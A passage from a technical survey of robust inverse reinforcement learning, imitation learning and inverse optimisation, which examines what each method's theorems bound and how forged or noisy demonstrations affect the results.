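But the theorem bounds the prediction loss, and the bound grows with the length of w*. With constants ignored and σ set to 1, a weight of 4.60 and 5 per cent contamination give a bound of √0.05 × 4.60, or about 1.03. In the two-option example, forged Bs could raise the prediction loss by at most 0.052, even with the ordinary fit. So for very consistent raters, the theorem's bound on prediction loss can be far too loose, and the theorem does not bound the error in the reward.

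Cleaning first also suits maximum-entropy IRL, because the demonstrations affect the fit only through their average features. One can replace that average with a robust mean, then add the penalty ε‖w‖ if a later shift is a concern. With a single feature of variance v, the error in the robust mean is of order √(vη). The first-order formula for altered demonstrations divides this error by v, so the error in the weight is of order √(η/v). For η = 0.05, √(η/v) is about 2.2 if the demonstrator picks A 99 per cent of the time and about 7 at 99.9 per cent, even though the estimate of the average feature is more accurate in the second case.

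## Imitation and reward learning against worst-case policies, rewards and dynamics

Some methods for imitation and IRL set the learner against an adversary that controls the demonstrator's policy, the reward or the transition probabilities. This adversary represents the learner's uncertainty rather than data tampering, so most of the resulting guarantees assume that the demonstrations are genuine.

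### Maximum entropy as a game

Maximum-entropy IRL solves a game of this kind. The learner announces a distribution q over paths, and the adversary then picks the demonstrator's distribution p, which can be any distribution whose average features equal the recorded average f̄. The learner's log loss is the average of −log q(ζ) over paths ζ drawn from p. The learner's best choice is the maximum-entropy distribution, and the loss it guarantees is that distribution's entropy. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) studies the link between entropy and such games, and Eysenbach and Levine (2019) restate its main result in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*

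The proof starts with a q of the form exp(w·f)/Z, whose loss on a path ζ is log Z − w·f(ζ). The average of this loss under p depends only on the average features, which the adversary cannot change, so every permitted p gives the same average loss. No other q can guarantee a lower average loss, because the adversary could choose the maximum-entropy distribution as p, and no forecast can have an average log loss below the entropy of the distribution it predicts.

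Suppose a driver has three routes, with 0, 1 and 2 tolls, and pays 0.5 tolls per trip on average. The maximum-entropy forecast assigns the routes probabilities of 61.6, 26.8 and 11.6 per cent, with a weight of −0.83 per toll. Its loss is 0.90 whether the driver splits the trips evenly between the first two routes or takes the toll-free route three times out of four and the two-toll route otherwise. A forecast of 49, 49 and 2 per cent would have a loss of 0.71 in the first case but 1.51 in the second.

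The guarantee holds only if the recorded average is right. If the true average is μ, the loss exceeds the guaranteed value by w·(f̄ − μ), which forged data can make positive. The Wasserstein penalty ε‖w‖ from the previous section covers this excess as long as μ is within ε of f̄.

When actions have random outcomes, the causal version of the maximum entropy principle lets each action depend on past outcomes but not on future ones. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to large populations of agents. Among the policies that match the expert's long-run features and leave the population's distribution over states unchanged, it chooses the one with the greatest causal entropy.

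### An adversary who chooses the reward

Eysenbach and Levine extend the result from prediction to control. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest sum of expected reward and entropy. They prove that this sum equals the lowest expected reward that an adversary can impose by choosing from the set

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − log q(a | s),

where q can be any policy.

In their example, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. The maximum-entropy policy picks the better action 73 per cent of the time and gets at least 2.31 under every reward in the set, while a policy that always picks the better action is guaranteed only 2. But the set is unusual because it excludes the original reward and, since −log q is never negative, contains only rewards at least as high as the original. Under the original reward, the maximum-entropy policy gets 1.73, while always picking the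 better action gets 2.

When a policy is trained on a recovered reward, the theorem supports relying on the entropy term to protect against errors in that reward only if the true reward lies in the theorem's set of rewards or above some member of it. Nothing in IRL ensures that it does.

### Distributionally robust imitation learning

Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, generalise the prediction game to other losses. Their method, DROIL, solves

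minimise over π̂: the maximum over π̌ in Ξ of L(π̂, π̌).

Here π̂ is the learner's policy and π̌ is the policy that the adversary assigns to the demonstrator. The adversary can choose any policy in Ξ, the set of policies whose expected features match the recorded average. L measures how differently the two policies behave, for example by the distance between the positions they lead to. Bashiri and colleagues prove that the solution is maximum-entropy IRL when L is log loss and policies are described as distributions over paths.

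For other losses, the adversary's best policy maximises a generalised entropy, which is the smallest expected loss any learner could achieve against that policy. Under 0–1 loss, where each wrong prediction counts as a loss of 1, this entropy is the error rate of the best guess. In the toll example, the adversary would split the trips evenly between the routes with 0 and 1 tolls, which makes every guess wrong at least half the time. The learner can guarantee an error rate of at most 0.5 by always predicting the toll-free route, because a driver who averages 0.5 tolls must take that route on at least half of trips.

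The game also produces reward weights, which are the Lagrange multipliers of the feature constraints. In this example, every penalty between 1/3 and 1 per toll solves the game equally well, so although the guaranteed error rate is exactly 0.5, the reward is uncertain by a factor of three even with perfect data.

An earlier algorithm described each player's policy as a mixture of deterministic policies, whose number grows exponentially. With 25 states, 4 actions and 10 time steps, there are 4²⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰. The algorithm used a procedure called double oracle, which adds deterministic policies one at a time, but it may still need exponentially many in the worst case.

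Bashiri and colleagues instead describe a policy by its occupancy measure, as Alipanah does in the Waterloo attack. This takes only 1,000 numbers in the example, and it makes the problem convex if the loss is a sum over state–action pairs. Log loss is not such a sum, so the reformulation does not cover maximum-entropy IRL.

In grid-world tests, DROIL converged in 1.6 seconds on the smallest problem (size 128), compared with 30.1 seconds for double oracle. On the largest (size 5,500), the times were 881 and 4,970 seconds. The two methods had nearly identical navigation costs. A loss based on distance in the grid led to fewer mispredicted actions than 0–1 loss or a random loss.

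Bashiri and colleagues tested noisy demonstrations on a simulated three-lane highway, 64 car lengths long, where the agent could drive up to four times as fast as traffic. They drew the demonstrations from a maximum-entropy policy. For each recovered reward, they computed the best deterministic policy and measured its regret and its share of wrong actions, both on the original highway and on four new random ones. Abbeel and Ng's method and maximum-margin planning got worse with more demonstrations, which made the demonstrator's mistakes more apparent. DROIL did very well on both measures.

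This test used random noise and included no forged demonstrations. DROIL matches the recorded averages, as maximum-entropy IRL does, so a forgery that shifts those averages also shifts the set Ξ. The comparison also left out maximum-entropy IRL, whose behavioural model generated the data, so the results do not show whether DROIL's more general game improves on this special case.

### Plausible experts and the worst reward

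Matching averages also fails when the recorded states are unrepresentative. A driving instructor may demonstrate mostly difficult junctions, which would then be more common in the record than in normal driving. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the actions the expert takes in each state, without estimating how often the expert visits it.

Let Π(D) be the set of policies that always take the recorded action in every recorded state. ROIL solves

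minimise over π in Π(D): the maximum over π_E in Π(D) and r in R of V(π_E, r) − V(π, r),

where V is the expected discounted reward and R contains the rewards w·φ whose absolute weights sum to at most 1. The adversary controls the expert's actions in all unrecorded states and also the reward. The loss is the shortfall from the expert's return, so it equals regret only if the expert is optimal. The basic method doesn't assume this.

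The worst reward always puts all its weight on a single feature, with a positive or negative sign. With k features, there are only 2k rewards to check, so a linear program can solve the problem. Geometrically, the learner finds the centre of the set of plausible feature expectations, which is the point that minimises the largest difference in any one feature from the points in the set.

If the data include a genuine demonstration in every state, Π(D) contains only the expert's policy, and ROIL recovers it exactly. Doko and colleagues show that two standard methods based on matching visit frequencies can fail even then. But ROIL can do much worse than the expert if the data miss a single state. In their example, the agent's first action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever or to one that gives −1. If the data do not cover the starting state, ROIL chooses each action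 with equal probability. For γ = 0.9, its expected return is 0, while the expert's is 9.

To get a useful bound, Doko and colleagues reintroduce an estimate of the expert's visit frequencies. They keep only the policies in Π(D) whose feature expectations lie within ε of the estimated ones. For every reward in R, the learner's shortfall is then at most ε plus the estimate's largest error in any one feature. This is essentially the known bound for frequency-matching methods, so the theorem does not cover ROIL's advantage with unrepresentative data.

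In experiments on a 40 × 40 grid world with up to 10,000 recorded actions, the frequency-matching methods failed when the recorded states came from random movement, even though every recorded action was the expert's. ROIL did well with both random and representative states. A version that also discarded rewards under which the expert would perform poorly did even better on small data sets.

The effect of a false recorded action depends on the other records for the same state. If the false record is the only one, every policy in Π(D) must take the false action there. The set then excludes the true expert, the guarantee no longer applies, and the learner copies the false action. If there is also a genuine record for that state, the definition of Π(D) requires two different actions with probability 1, so no policy satisfies it.

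The linear program handles conflicting records differently. In a state with recorded actions, it forbids only the actions that were never recorded there, so it allows any mixture of the true and false actions. The true expert remains in the set, but the set is larger and the guaranteed shortfall may be too. One false record is enough to allow an action in a state, even if there are a thousand genuine records of another action. In the 40 × 40 grid with four actions, 4,800 false records, three per state, would remove every constraint, however many genuine records there were.

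An extension for experts who randomise requires the policy to stay within a tolerance of the recorded action frequencies in each state. Ignoring sampling error, the true expert's policy then stays in the set as long as the share of false data in each state is within the tolerance. That share can be far above η in states the expert rarely visits.

### When the learner's environment differs from the expert's

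In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020), Viano, Huang and colleagues study a learner whose environment has the same states, actions and true reward as the expert's but different transition probabilities, as might happen if the expert drove a different car. The learner sees only how often the expert visits each state. Among the policies that produce the same frequencies in its own environment, it finds the one with the greatest causal entropy. The learner's reward depends only on the state, because the value of an action changes with the dynamics.

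Let d be the largest difference between the two environments' transition probabilities for any state and action, summed over next states. Compared with a learner whose demonstrations came from the right environment, the return differs by at most

γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. If γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and 1 per cent of the probability goes to the wrong next state, then d = 0.02 and the bound is 1.8, on a scale where returns range from −10 to 10. The theorem presupposes that the learner can reproduce the expert's frequencies at all. If the learner's car skids and the expert's did not, this may be impossible.

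Viano and colleagues use a small example to show how the loss arises. A good action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad action leads to one that gives −1. The agent never leaves either state. In the expert's environment, the good action fails 10 per cent of the time and leads to the bad state. The expert always tries the good action, so it ends up in the good state 90 per cent of the time. In the learner's environment the good action never fails, so the learner matches the expert's 90 per cent by choosing the bad action one time in ten. With γ = 0.9, its return is 7.2, whereas always choosing the good action would give 9.

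Both this loss and the bound are proportional to d, but with d now 0.2, the loss is 1.8 and the bound is 18. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight based on this example, which confirms the dependence on d but not the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

To fix this, they add an opponent that takes control of the agent with probability 1 − α at each step and makes the worst available move. The learner and opponent together must match the expert's visit frequencies, and afterwards the learner acts alone. In the example with α = 0.9, the opponent causes the 10 per cent of failures, so the learner matches the data by always choosing the good action, and its loss falls to zero.

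The general theorem for the robust algorithm is less favourable, because it adds 2(1 − α) to γd in the bound. This gives a bound of 38 for this example, although no two returns can differ by more than 20. The bound can improve when the learner cannot match the expert's frequencies, if α is chosen well. Otherwise, the evidence for the method is the example and the experiments. In grid worlds where the expert's moves failed at random up to 20 per cent of the time, the robust algorithm with the best of four values of α beat the standard one as the mismatch grew. It was sometimes slightly worse when the expert's environment had little noise.

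*Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same opponent for a learner that trains in an inaccurate simulator but will act in the expert's environment. With a suitable α, policies trained on simulated robots with the wrong mass or joint friction transferred better than those trained with the standard method. Choosing α still required some access to the expert's environment.

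### Worst-case dynamics where the data are silent

A learner with only a fixed data set may not know the transition probabilities even for its own environment. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the expert's reward together with the expert's beliefs about the dynamics. Their prior is proportional to

exp(λ Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a)),

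where the sum runs over the recorded transitions and P̂ is the expert's supposed model of the environment. A large λ expresses confidence that the expert understands the environment well.

This formulation has no explicit adversary, but it can still make the learner plan against pessimistic dynamics outside the data. When λ is large, P̂ must agree with the recorded transitions. The log-likelihood of the expert's actions is then approximately the expert's total reward minus the best value the learner could obtain under P̂, counting an entropy bonus. The fit can therefore raise the likelihood by making P̂ less favourable to the learner where there are no data, which lowers that best value. Suppose a commuter never takes a certain side street. The data fit equally well whether the street is a shortcut or a dead end, but a shortcut would make the commuter's choices look poor, so the fit favours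 the dead end.

Wei and colleagues bound the difference in return between the learner and the expert by

ε_π/(1 − γ) + γ(C + 1)R_max √(2ε_P)/(1 − γ)².

Here ε_π is the learner's log loss on the expert's actions, ε_P is the average error of P̂ on the expert's state–action pairs, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and C limits how much more often the learner visits any pair than the expert does. The proof uses the recovered reward to relate log loss to return, so the bound applies to return measured by that reward plus the entropy bonus and doesn't directly guarantee anything about the true reward.

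The joint estimate has its own identification problem. A driver may take a road because they like it or because they wrongly believe it is fast. Wei and colleagues note that the prior only partly separates these explanations. They compared the recovered reward with the true one in a 5 × 5 grid world. With λ = 0.001, the method assigned high reward to squares far from the goal, and its model of the dynamics allowed many impossible diagonal moves towards the goal. With λ at 0.5 or 10, the high rewards were close to the goal.

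In simulated robot tasks with 10 expert trajectories, the two versions of the method beat earlier algorithms in 6 of 9 settings. They did clearly worse in one, where the data covered little of the expert's behaviour and the pessimism may have been excessive. The pessimism applies only to missing data, so a forged action still enters the likelihood in the same way as a genuine one.

### Robust imitation without a reward

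*Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also calls its problem DROIL, but its adversary controls the transition probabilities rather than the demonstrator's policy. For every state and action, the adversary can move a share ρ′ of the probability to other next states. The learner minimises its worst-case imitation loss, averaged over the states the expert would visit under the altered dynamics.

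The expert's policy stays the same when the dynamics change, so a perfect copy of it has zero loss under any dynamics, even if ice on the road has made the expert's usual driving dangerous. The method helps a learner that can't copy the expert perfectly by prioritizing accuracy in states that would become more common after a change, but it does not infer how the expert would adapt.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that when the transition probabilities change by at most ρ′, the expert's visit frequencies change by at most ρ′/(1 − γ) in total variation. For γ = 0.99, this bound reaches 1, the maximum possible distance, when the transition probabilities change by 1 per cent. They therefore add balance equations, which rule out visit frequencies that no dynamics could produce. An earlier robust method lacked this restriction.

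The method works with frequencies of triples (state, action, next state), so it doesn't need the unknown dynamics. Finding the worst case then reduces to reweighting the recorded triples. This allows training on a fixed data set, but the adversary can't introduce states that the expert never visited. As with other φ-divergence methods, forged records can gain weight.

The method kept a higher return than ordinary behaviour cloning and the earlier robust method on three of four simulated robots when gravity, stiffness or motor strength changed. On the fourth, HalfCheetah, it did best under changes in stiffness but declined more steeply under extra damping and friction. Agrawal and colleagues tuned it on only one robot, whereas the earlier robust method had separate settings for each. These tests measured return, not the imitation loss that the optimisation controls.

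### Costs for linear systems

For linear control systems, *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (Nguyen and Dao, 2026) recovers a cost function instead of a reward. The standard cost is the sum of a quadratic penalty on the state and another on the control input. In general, infinitely many such costs explain the same controller.

Conversely, if the learner's system differs from the expert's, the controller that reproduces the expert's motion may not be optimal for any standard cost. In their example, the input acts on the first of two state variables, and a stable controller responds only to the second. But every standard cost of the required kind would make the optimal controller respond to the first as well.

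Nguyen and Dao therefore add a term that combines state and input to the cost, and prove that every stabilising controller can be explained by some cost of this extended form. This removes the obstacle, but it means that a good fit is no evidence that the controller reflects the expert's real aims.

The robust design fits one cost function to a population of randomly perturbed systems by minimising the average squared difference between the expert's closed-loop dynamics and those of each system. The distribution of the perturbations must be known, and there is no adversary. Because the design minimises an average, the error on an individual system can be large even when the average is low.

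### Safe policies and wrong rewards

The table shows what the adversary controls in each method and what the theory limits.

| Method | What the adversary controls | What the theory limits |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Demonstrator's behaviour, given its average features | Log loss |
| DROIL (Bashiri and colleagues) | The same | The chosen imitation loss |
| Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning | Reward, within a special set | Return |
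| ROIL | Expert's actions in unrecorded states, and the reward | Shortfall from the expert's return |
| Opponent method (Viano and colleagues) | Some of the learner's moves | Difference in return from a learner without mismatch |
| Bayesian robust IRL | Dynamics outside the data | Difference in return under the recovered reward |
| Offline robust imitation (Agrawal and colleagues) | Dynamics near the original | Imitation loss |

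None of these theorems limits the error in the recovered reward. Log loss and imitation loss measure behaviour, which many rewards can explain equally well. ROIL's bounds on return hold for every reward in the set R at once, so proving them doesn't require identifying the true reward. With a genuine demonstration in every state, ROIL copies the expert exactly and matches the expert's return under every reward in R, even those under which the expert performs terribly, but it doesn't rule out any reward in R.

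The example with the failing action shows the same gap for a method that does produce a reward. The good state is truly better than the bad one by 2 per step, or 18 in total after discounting. The standard learner chooses the good action with 90 per cent probability, which corresponds to a total advantage of log 9, about 2.2. The robust learner must choose the good action with certainty. No finite reward produces that in a maximum-entropy model, so its estimate of the advantage grows without limit, and its reward is wrong even though its policy is optimal.

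A planner that picks the action with the higher reward chooses correctly with either learner's reward if the good action carries no penalty. If the penalty is 5, a planner using the standard learner's reward picks the bad action and does 13 worse than it would have with the good one. A planner using the robust learner's reward still picks the good action when the penalty is 30, and does 12 worse than it would have with the bad one.

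## Distributionally robust inverse optimisation

Inverse optimisation is the one-step counterpart of IRL. An agent repeatedly solves an optimisation problem, and an observer who knows the constraints tries to infer the objective from the agent's choices. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) applies DRO to this problem. Its adversary changes the distribution of the recorded data, so its guarantee covers noisy records, which most guarantees in the previous section do not. The guarantee limits errors in predicting the agent's decisions, but not errors in the inferred objective.

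### Signals, responses and candidate objectives

In each round, the agent receives a signal s, a list of m numbers such as prices. The agent picks a response x, a list of n numbers, from the permitted set X(s) to minimise an objective F(s, x), which corresponds to a negative utility. The observer knows X(s) and has N recorded signal-response pairs. The observer then selects one of a family of candidate objectives F_θ and uses it to predict responses to new signals. The family must exclude constant objectives, since these make every response optimal.

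Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues consider three reasons why there may be no candidate objective that fits the data perfectly. The family may not contain the agent's true objective or any other objective with the same preferences. Measurement noise may have altered the recorded signals or responses, sometimes enough that a recorded response breaks the agent's constraints. Or the agent may have bounded rationality and settle for any response whose objective value is within δ of the best.

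Noise and bounded rationality can produce the same records. If the records are noisy, the observer wants to predict the clean response, but if the agent is imperfect, the observer wants to predict what the agent will actually do, including its mistakes. An observer who knows δ can therefore use a loss that is zero for every response within δ of the best. If bounded rationality is the only problem, the observer can also estimate δ as the smallest value for which some candidate explains every response.

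### Four ways to score a candidate

Suppose a household can set its thermostat to any temperature from 15 to 25 degrees and chooses 18. The candidate objective is to minimise (x − 14)², where x is the temperature, so the best permitted setting is 15. The table defines four losses and gives their values for this choice.

| Loss | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | (F(s, x) − F_θ(s, x))² | Unknown |
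| Predictability | Squared distance from x to the nearest response that is optimal under F_θ | 9 |
| Suboptimality | F_θ(s, x) minus the lowest permitted value of F_θ | 15 |
| First-order | Maximum over permitted y of ∇F_θ(s, x)·(x − y) | 24 |

The first-order loss multiplies the slope of the candidate at the observed response, here 8, by the furthest possible move downhill, here 3 degrees.

If F_θ is convex and differentiable in x, the last three losses always satisfy

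first-order ≥ suboptimality ≥ (γ/2) × predictability,

where γ is the smallest curvature of F_θ in any direction (not the discount factor). In the example γ is 2, so the inequality reads 24 ≥ 15 ≥ 9.

The first part holds because a convex function lies above its tangents. For any alternative y, F_θ(x) − F_θ(y) is therefore at most ∇F_θ(x)·(x − y), and taking the maximum over y on both sides gives the result. For the second part, let x̂ be the best response under the candidate. Curvature implies that

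F_θ(x) ≥ F_θ(x̂) + ∇F_θ(x̂)·(x − x̂) + (γ/2)‖x − x̂‖².

The middle term on the right can't be negative, because otherwise a small step from x̂ towards x would lower the cost. Dropping it shows that the suboptimality loss is at least γ/2 times the predictability loss.

The identifiability loss is the only one of the four that measures the error in the objective, and the observer cannot compute it because F is unknown. Suppose the household's true cost is 2(x − 14)² + 5. It would then choose 15 degrees, and the other three losses would be zero. But the true cost of this choice is 7 and the candidate cost is 1, so the identifiability loss is 36. More data would not help because, as with the shopper's utility, any strictly increasing transformation of the cost leads to the same choices. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues conclude that F cannot be learned from such data, only which responses are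 optimal for each signal.

The predictability loss is closest to what the observer wants, but minimising its average is NP-hard even when the agent's problem is convex. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore propose the suboptimality loss, which is convex in θ if the candidate objectives are linear in θ. The choice of loss also depends on where the errors arise. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses a loss on decisions when noise is added to the optimal response, and the suboptimality loss when noise changes the objective before the agent optimises. It constructs a set of likely values of θ for each case.

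The suboptimality loss differs from regret because it measures cost under the candidate objective rather than the true one. Suppose the true costs of options A and B are 1 and 0, and their candidate costs are 0.99 and 1. The agent picks B, which has a suboptimality loss of 0.01. An observer who follows the candidate objective picks A and has a regret of 1.

### The radius and the certificate

The robust observer minimises the worst-case risk over all distributions of signals and permitted responses within a Wasserstein distance ε of the record. The risk can be the average loss or the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share α of cases. With α = 0.1, the guarantee covers the average loss in the worst tenth of decisions. The risk can also be the value-at-risk, the loss exceeded in only a share α of cases. This measure tolerates some outliers, because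 a candidate that explains all but a share α of the records has a value-at-risk of zero. However, the convex programs in the paper are for CVaR.

As in other DRO problems, the optimal value is a certificate for the risk on clean, unseen data if the ball contains the clean distribution. The certificate is valid even if the family doesn't contain the true objective, although it then tends to be larger. The ball contains the clean distribution with a chosen probability if

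ε ≥ ε₀ + ε_N.

Here ε₀ is a known upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between the noisy and clean distributions. The sampling term ε_N covers the difference between N noisy records and the distribution they come from. If the data have light tails and N is large enough, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues give it as a constant times

N^(−min(p/(m + n), 1/2)),

where p is the order of the Wasserstein distance (p = 1 uses the average distance moved and p = 2 the root-mean-square distance). The proof is the triangle inequality: the distance from the record to the clean distribution is at most the distance from the record to the noisy distribution plus the distance from there to the clean one.

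The exponent makes the sampling term shrink very slowly. If m + n = 10 and p = 1, the exponent is 1/10, so halving the sampling term takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data. Suppose ε₀ = 0.1 and the sampling term is 0.4 with 100 records, which gives a radius of 0.5. The radius falls to 0.3 with 102,400 records and to 0.2 with about 105 million, but it never falls below 0.1, because more records don't reduce the noise in each one.

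For p = 2, the stated exponent seems too optimistic. The root-mean-square distance is never smaller than the average distance, so it can't shrink faster. The exponent fits the squared distance instead.

The theorem assumes independent records, but the same argument covers an adversary who edits the records after they are collected, as long as the edits move them by at most ε₀ on average. If an adversary forges 5 per cent of the thermostat settings and can move each by at most 10 degrees, the average change is at most 0.5 degrees, so ε₀ = 0.5 is enough.

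When the noise mechanism is known, the observer doesn't have to add ε₀ to the radius. *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (2025) defines the ambiguity set as all clean distributions that, after the known noise is applied to them, are within ε of the noisy record.

The rate is slow mostly because the ball must contain the whole distribution, although the observer only needs accurate losses for the candidates. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Kitaoka for problems with whole-number decisions, where the expected suboptimality is of order √(d/N) for d unknown weights. Halving that bound takes only four times the data. However, the result assumes every observed action is optimal.

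### From suboptimality to predicted decisions

Because of the ordering of the losses, a certificate for suboptimality also gives one for predictability. If every candidate has curvature of at least γ > 0 and the average suboptimality is at most J with a given probability, then the average squared distance between predicted and actual responses is at most (2/γ)J with the same probability. The first-order loss also gives such a bound, but its certificate is at least as large, which is a reason to prefer the suboptimality loss.

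With enough curvature, the certificate also limits regret. Suppose that J = 0.02 and γ = 2, and that the true cost changes by at most 3 per unit of distance between responses. The root-mean-square distance between predicted and actual responses is then at most √0.02 ≈ 0.14, so the average regret is at most 3 × √0.02 ≈ 0.42. The observer needs another source for the limit of 3, because they can't infer the scale of the true cost from the choices.

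Unfortunately, the problem is easiest to solve when the candidates have no curvature. The table lists the main cases in which linear or similar convex constraints define the permitted set.

| Candidate objectives | Robust problem with the suboptimality loss | Is 2/γ finite? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the response, with fixed weights | Exact convex program | No |
| Linear in the response, with weights that depend on the signal | NP-hard; a convex program gives an upper bound | No |
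| Quadratic, with curvature of at least 2 | NP-hard; a convex program gives an upper bound | Yes, at most 1 |
| Weighted sums of fixed convex functions | A convex program gives an upper bound | Only if the curvature has a positive lower limit |

For linear candidates, the observer must fix the scale of θ to exclude θ = 0. Setting the component with the largest absolute value to 1 or −1 splits the search into 2n convex programs. Even computing the worst-case risk of a single quadratic candidate from a single record is NP-hard. If the ball is large enough, the adversary can move the response anywhere in a box, and the worst case is the maximum of a convex quadratic function over that box, which is attained at one of its 2ⁿ corners.

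The upper bounds are still useful because an observer who minimises one gets a valid certificate for the worst-case risk, although it may be larger than necessary. For quadratic candidates, a check on the solution can show that the bound is exact. In the experiments, solutions often passed this check when the radius was not too large.

### Experiments with random noise

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues first tested linear objectives on 100 random problems with 10 records each. The recorded responses had objective values up to 1 above the optimum. The main baseline minimised the average first-order loss. For linear candidate objectives, this loss equals the suboptimality loss, so the baseline is their method with a radius of zero.

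With 10 signal and 10 response variables, robustness lowered the average suboptimality on clean test data from 0.14 to 0.12 and the squared prediction error from 0.61 to 0.56. With 50 of each, suboptimality fell from 0.62 to 0.54, but the prediction error was 1.4 for both methods. When the researchers treated the same imperfections as bounded rationality and gave the robust method the true δ, suboptimality in the smaller problem fell from 0.043 to 0.025. The robust method's prediction error was slightly higher than the competitor's in most settings.

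Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues also tried minimising the predictability loss directly. On small problems, the robust method predicted better even though it minimised a different loss, and they conclude that robustness may matter more than choosing the right loss. But they limited the solver for the predictability loss to 2,000 iterations, and it found no feasible solution when given more than 10 records, so its poor results may reflect an unfinished search.

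The task in a second set of experiments was to infer a consumer's quadratic utility for 10 products from 20 purchases. Each table cell gives the average suboptimality, followed by the squared prediction error.

| Imperfection | First-order loss | Suboptimality loss, zero radius | Robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy purchases that meet the constraints | 0.32, 1.3 | 0.086, 0.47 | 0.079, 0.39 |
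| Noisy purchases that may break them | 0.092, 0.63 | Unbounded | 0.040, 0.24 |
| True utility not quadratic | 0.83, 2.8 | 0.62, 2.4 | 0.60, 2.2 |

In the first and third rows, most of the advantage over the first-order method comes from the change of loss, and robustness adds a smaller improvement. In the second row, robustness is essential. A recorded purchase that breaks the constraints can have a lower value under the fitted objective than every permitted purchase, which makes its loss negative, and fitting can then push this loss down without limit. The robust method considers only distributions of permitted purchases. The best radius was usually the smallest for which the ball contained any such distribution.

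These results don't test the certificates. The constants in the formula for ε_N depend on the tails of the unknown distribution, so the researchers chose the radius by cross-validation, which doesn't ensure that the ball contains the clean distribution. The consumer experiment allowed candidates with almost no curvature, so the factor 2/γ had no finite limit. All the noise was random rather than adversarial. The simulations had known true objectives, but the tables report only errors about decisions.

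### Several objectives at once

People who agree on the facts may still weigh their goals differently. Given the same forecasts, one investor may accept high risk for a high return while another prefers safety. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, Dong and Zeng (2020) infer the shared parameters, such as the forecast returns, from many people's decisions without knowing how each person weighs the goals.

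Each decision should be Pareto optimal, meaning no permitted alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. Since the weights are unknown, the observer can predict only the set of Pareto-optimal decisions. The loss, the counterpart of the predictability loss, is the squared distance from the observed decision y to this set. Dong and Zeng approximate the set by K points, each optimal for one choice of weights.

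The duality for Wasserstein balls described earlier gives the problem

minimise over θ, λ and v: ελ + the average of vᵢ,

subject to ℓ(y, θ) − λ‖y − yᵢ‖ ≤ vᵢ for every record i and every possible decision y.

This is a semi-infinite program, with finitely many variables but infinitely many constraints. Dong and Zeng's algorithm first solves the problem without any of these constraints. For each record, it then finds the decision y whose missing constraint is violated most, adds that constraint, and solves the problem again. It repeats this until no violation exceeds a tolerance δ. Others have since used the algorithm to reconstruct utilities.

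The algorithm always stops because every unfinished round produces a solution at least a fixed distance from all earlier ones, and only finitely many such solutions fit in a bounded region. This gives a limit on the number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of records plus the number of unknown parameters. In a portfolio test with 20 records and 4 unknown returns, the exponent would be 25, but the algorithm finished in 8 rounds. Each round can still require a lot of computation because it involves a non-convex problem with binary variables.

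Their statistical guarantee compares the learned parameter with the one that would be best if the observer knew the distribution P of the observed decisions. The two parameters' worst-case losses over distributions within ε of P differ by at most a constant divided by √N. The exponent of N doesn't worsen with dimension here, because the ball is centred on P and its radius doesn't need to cover sampling error. The theorem requires bounded decisions and strongly convex objectives.

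The constant is large, however. The main term is 960/√N when there is one unknown parameter and the curvature λ of the objectives, their sensitivity κ to the parameter, and the limits on the parameter, the permitted decisions and the observed decisions all equal 1. In that case the loss can't exceed 4, so the bound is uninformative below 57,600 records. The published formula also seems to contain an algebraic error. It has 1/κ where the preceding step of the proof gives κ/λ, so it wrongly implies that learning gets harder as the objectives become less sensitive.

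P is the distribution of the noisy decisions, so the theorem doesn't show that the method removes noise. The theorem does bound the loss on clean decisions if their distribution is within ε of P, but that loss measures distance to a Pareto set, not error in θ.

Dong and Zeng tested the method on a problem with two quadratic objectives, adding noise of up to 0.25 to each coordinate of the decisions. The robust version had lower prediction errors, especially with few records. But they tried five radii from 0.0001 to 1 and reported the one with the lowest prediction error. The smallest radius is almost the same as no robustness, so picking the best of the five favours the robust method. In the portfolio test, they rounded 20 optimal portfolios of 8 stocks to the nearest thousandth. The robust estimate gave a risk-return trade-off curve closer to the true one. They did not report how close the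 four recovered returns were to the true returns.

### Corrupted decisions that arrive one at a time

Recent work on corrupted decisions often studies a learner who recommends an action before each of the agent's choices. The agent picks the permitted action x with the highest value w·x, where w is a hidden vector of d weights. The learner sees the choice but not its value. Regret is the total value lost by the learner's recommendations, measured with the agent's true weights. The regret bounds hold for any sequence of sets of permitted actions.

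*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) studies problems such as choosing 3 items out of 10, where the agent can improve any suboptimal choice by a single swap. If the agent keeps item i when it could have swapped it for item j, then i must be worth more than j, and the learner records this as an arrow from i to j. Genuine choices never produce a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. When a cycle appears, at least one choice must have been corrupt, and the algorithm restarts. With at most C corrupt choices, the regret is of order (C + 1)d log d regardless of the number of rounds, and the algorithm doesn't need C as an input.

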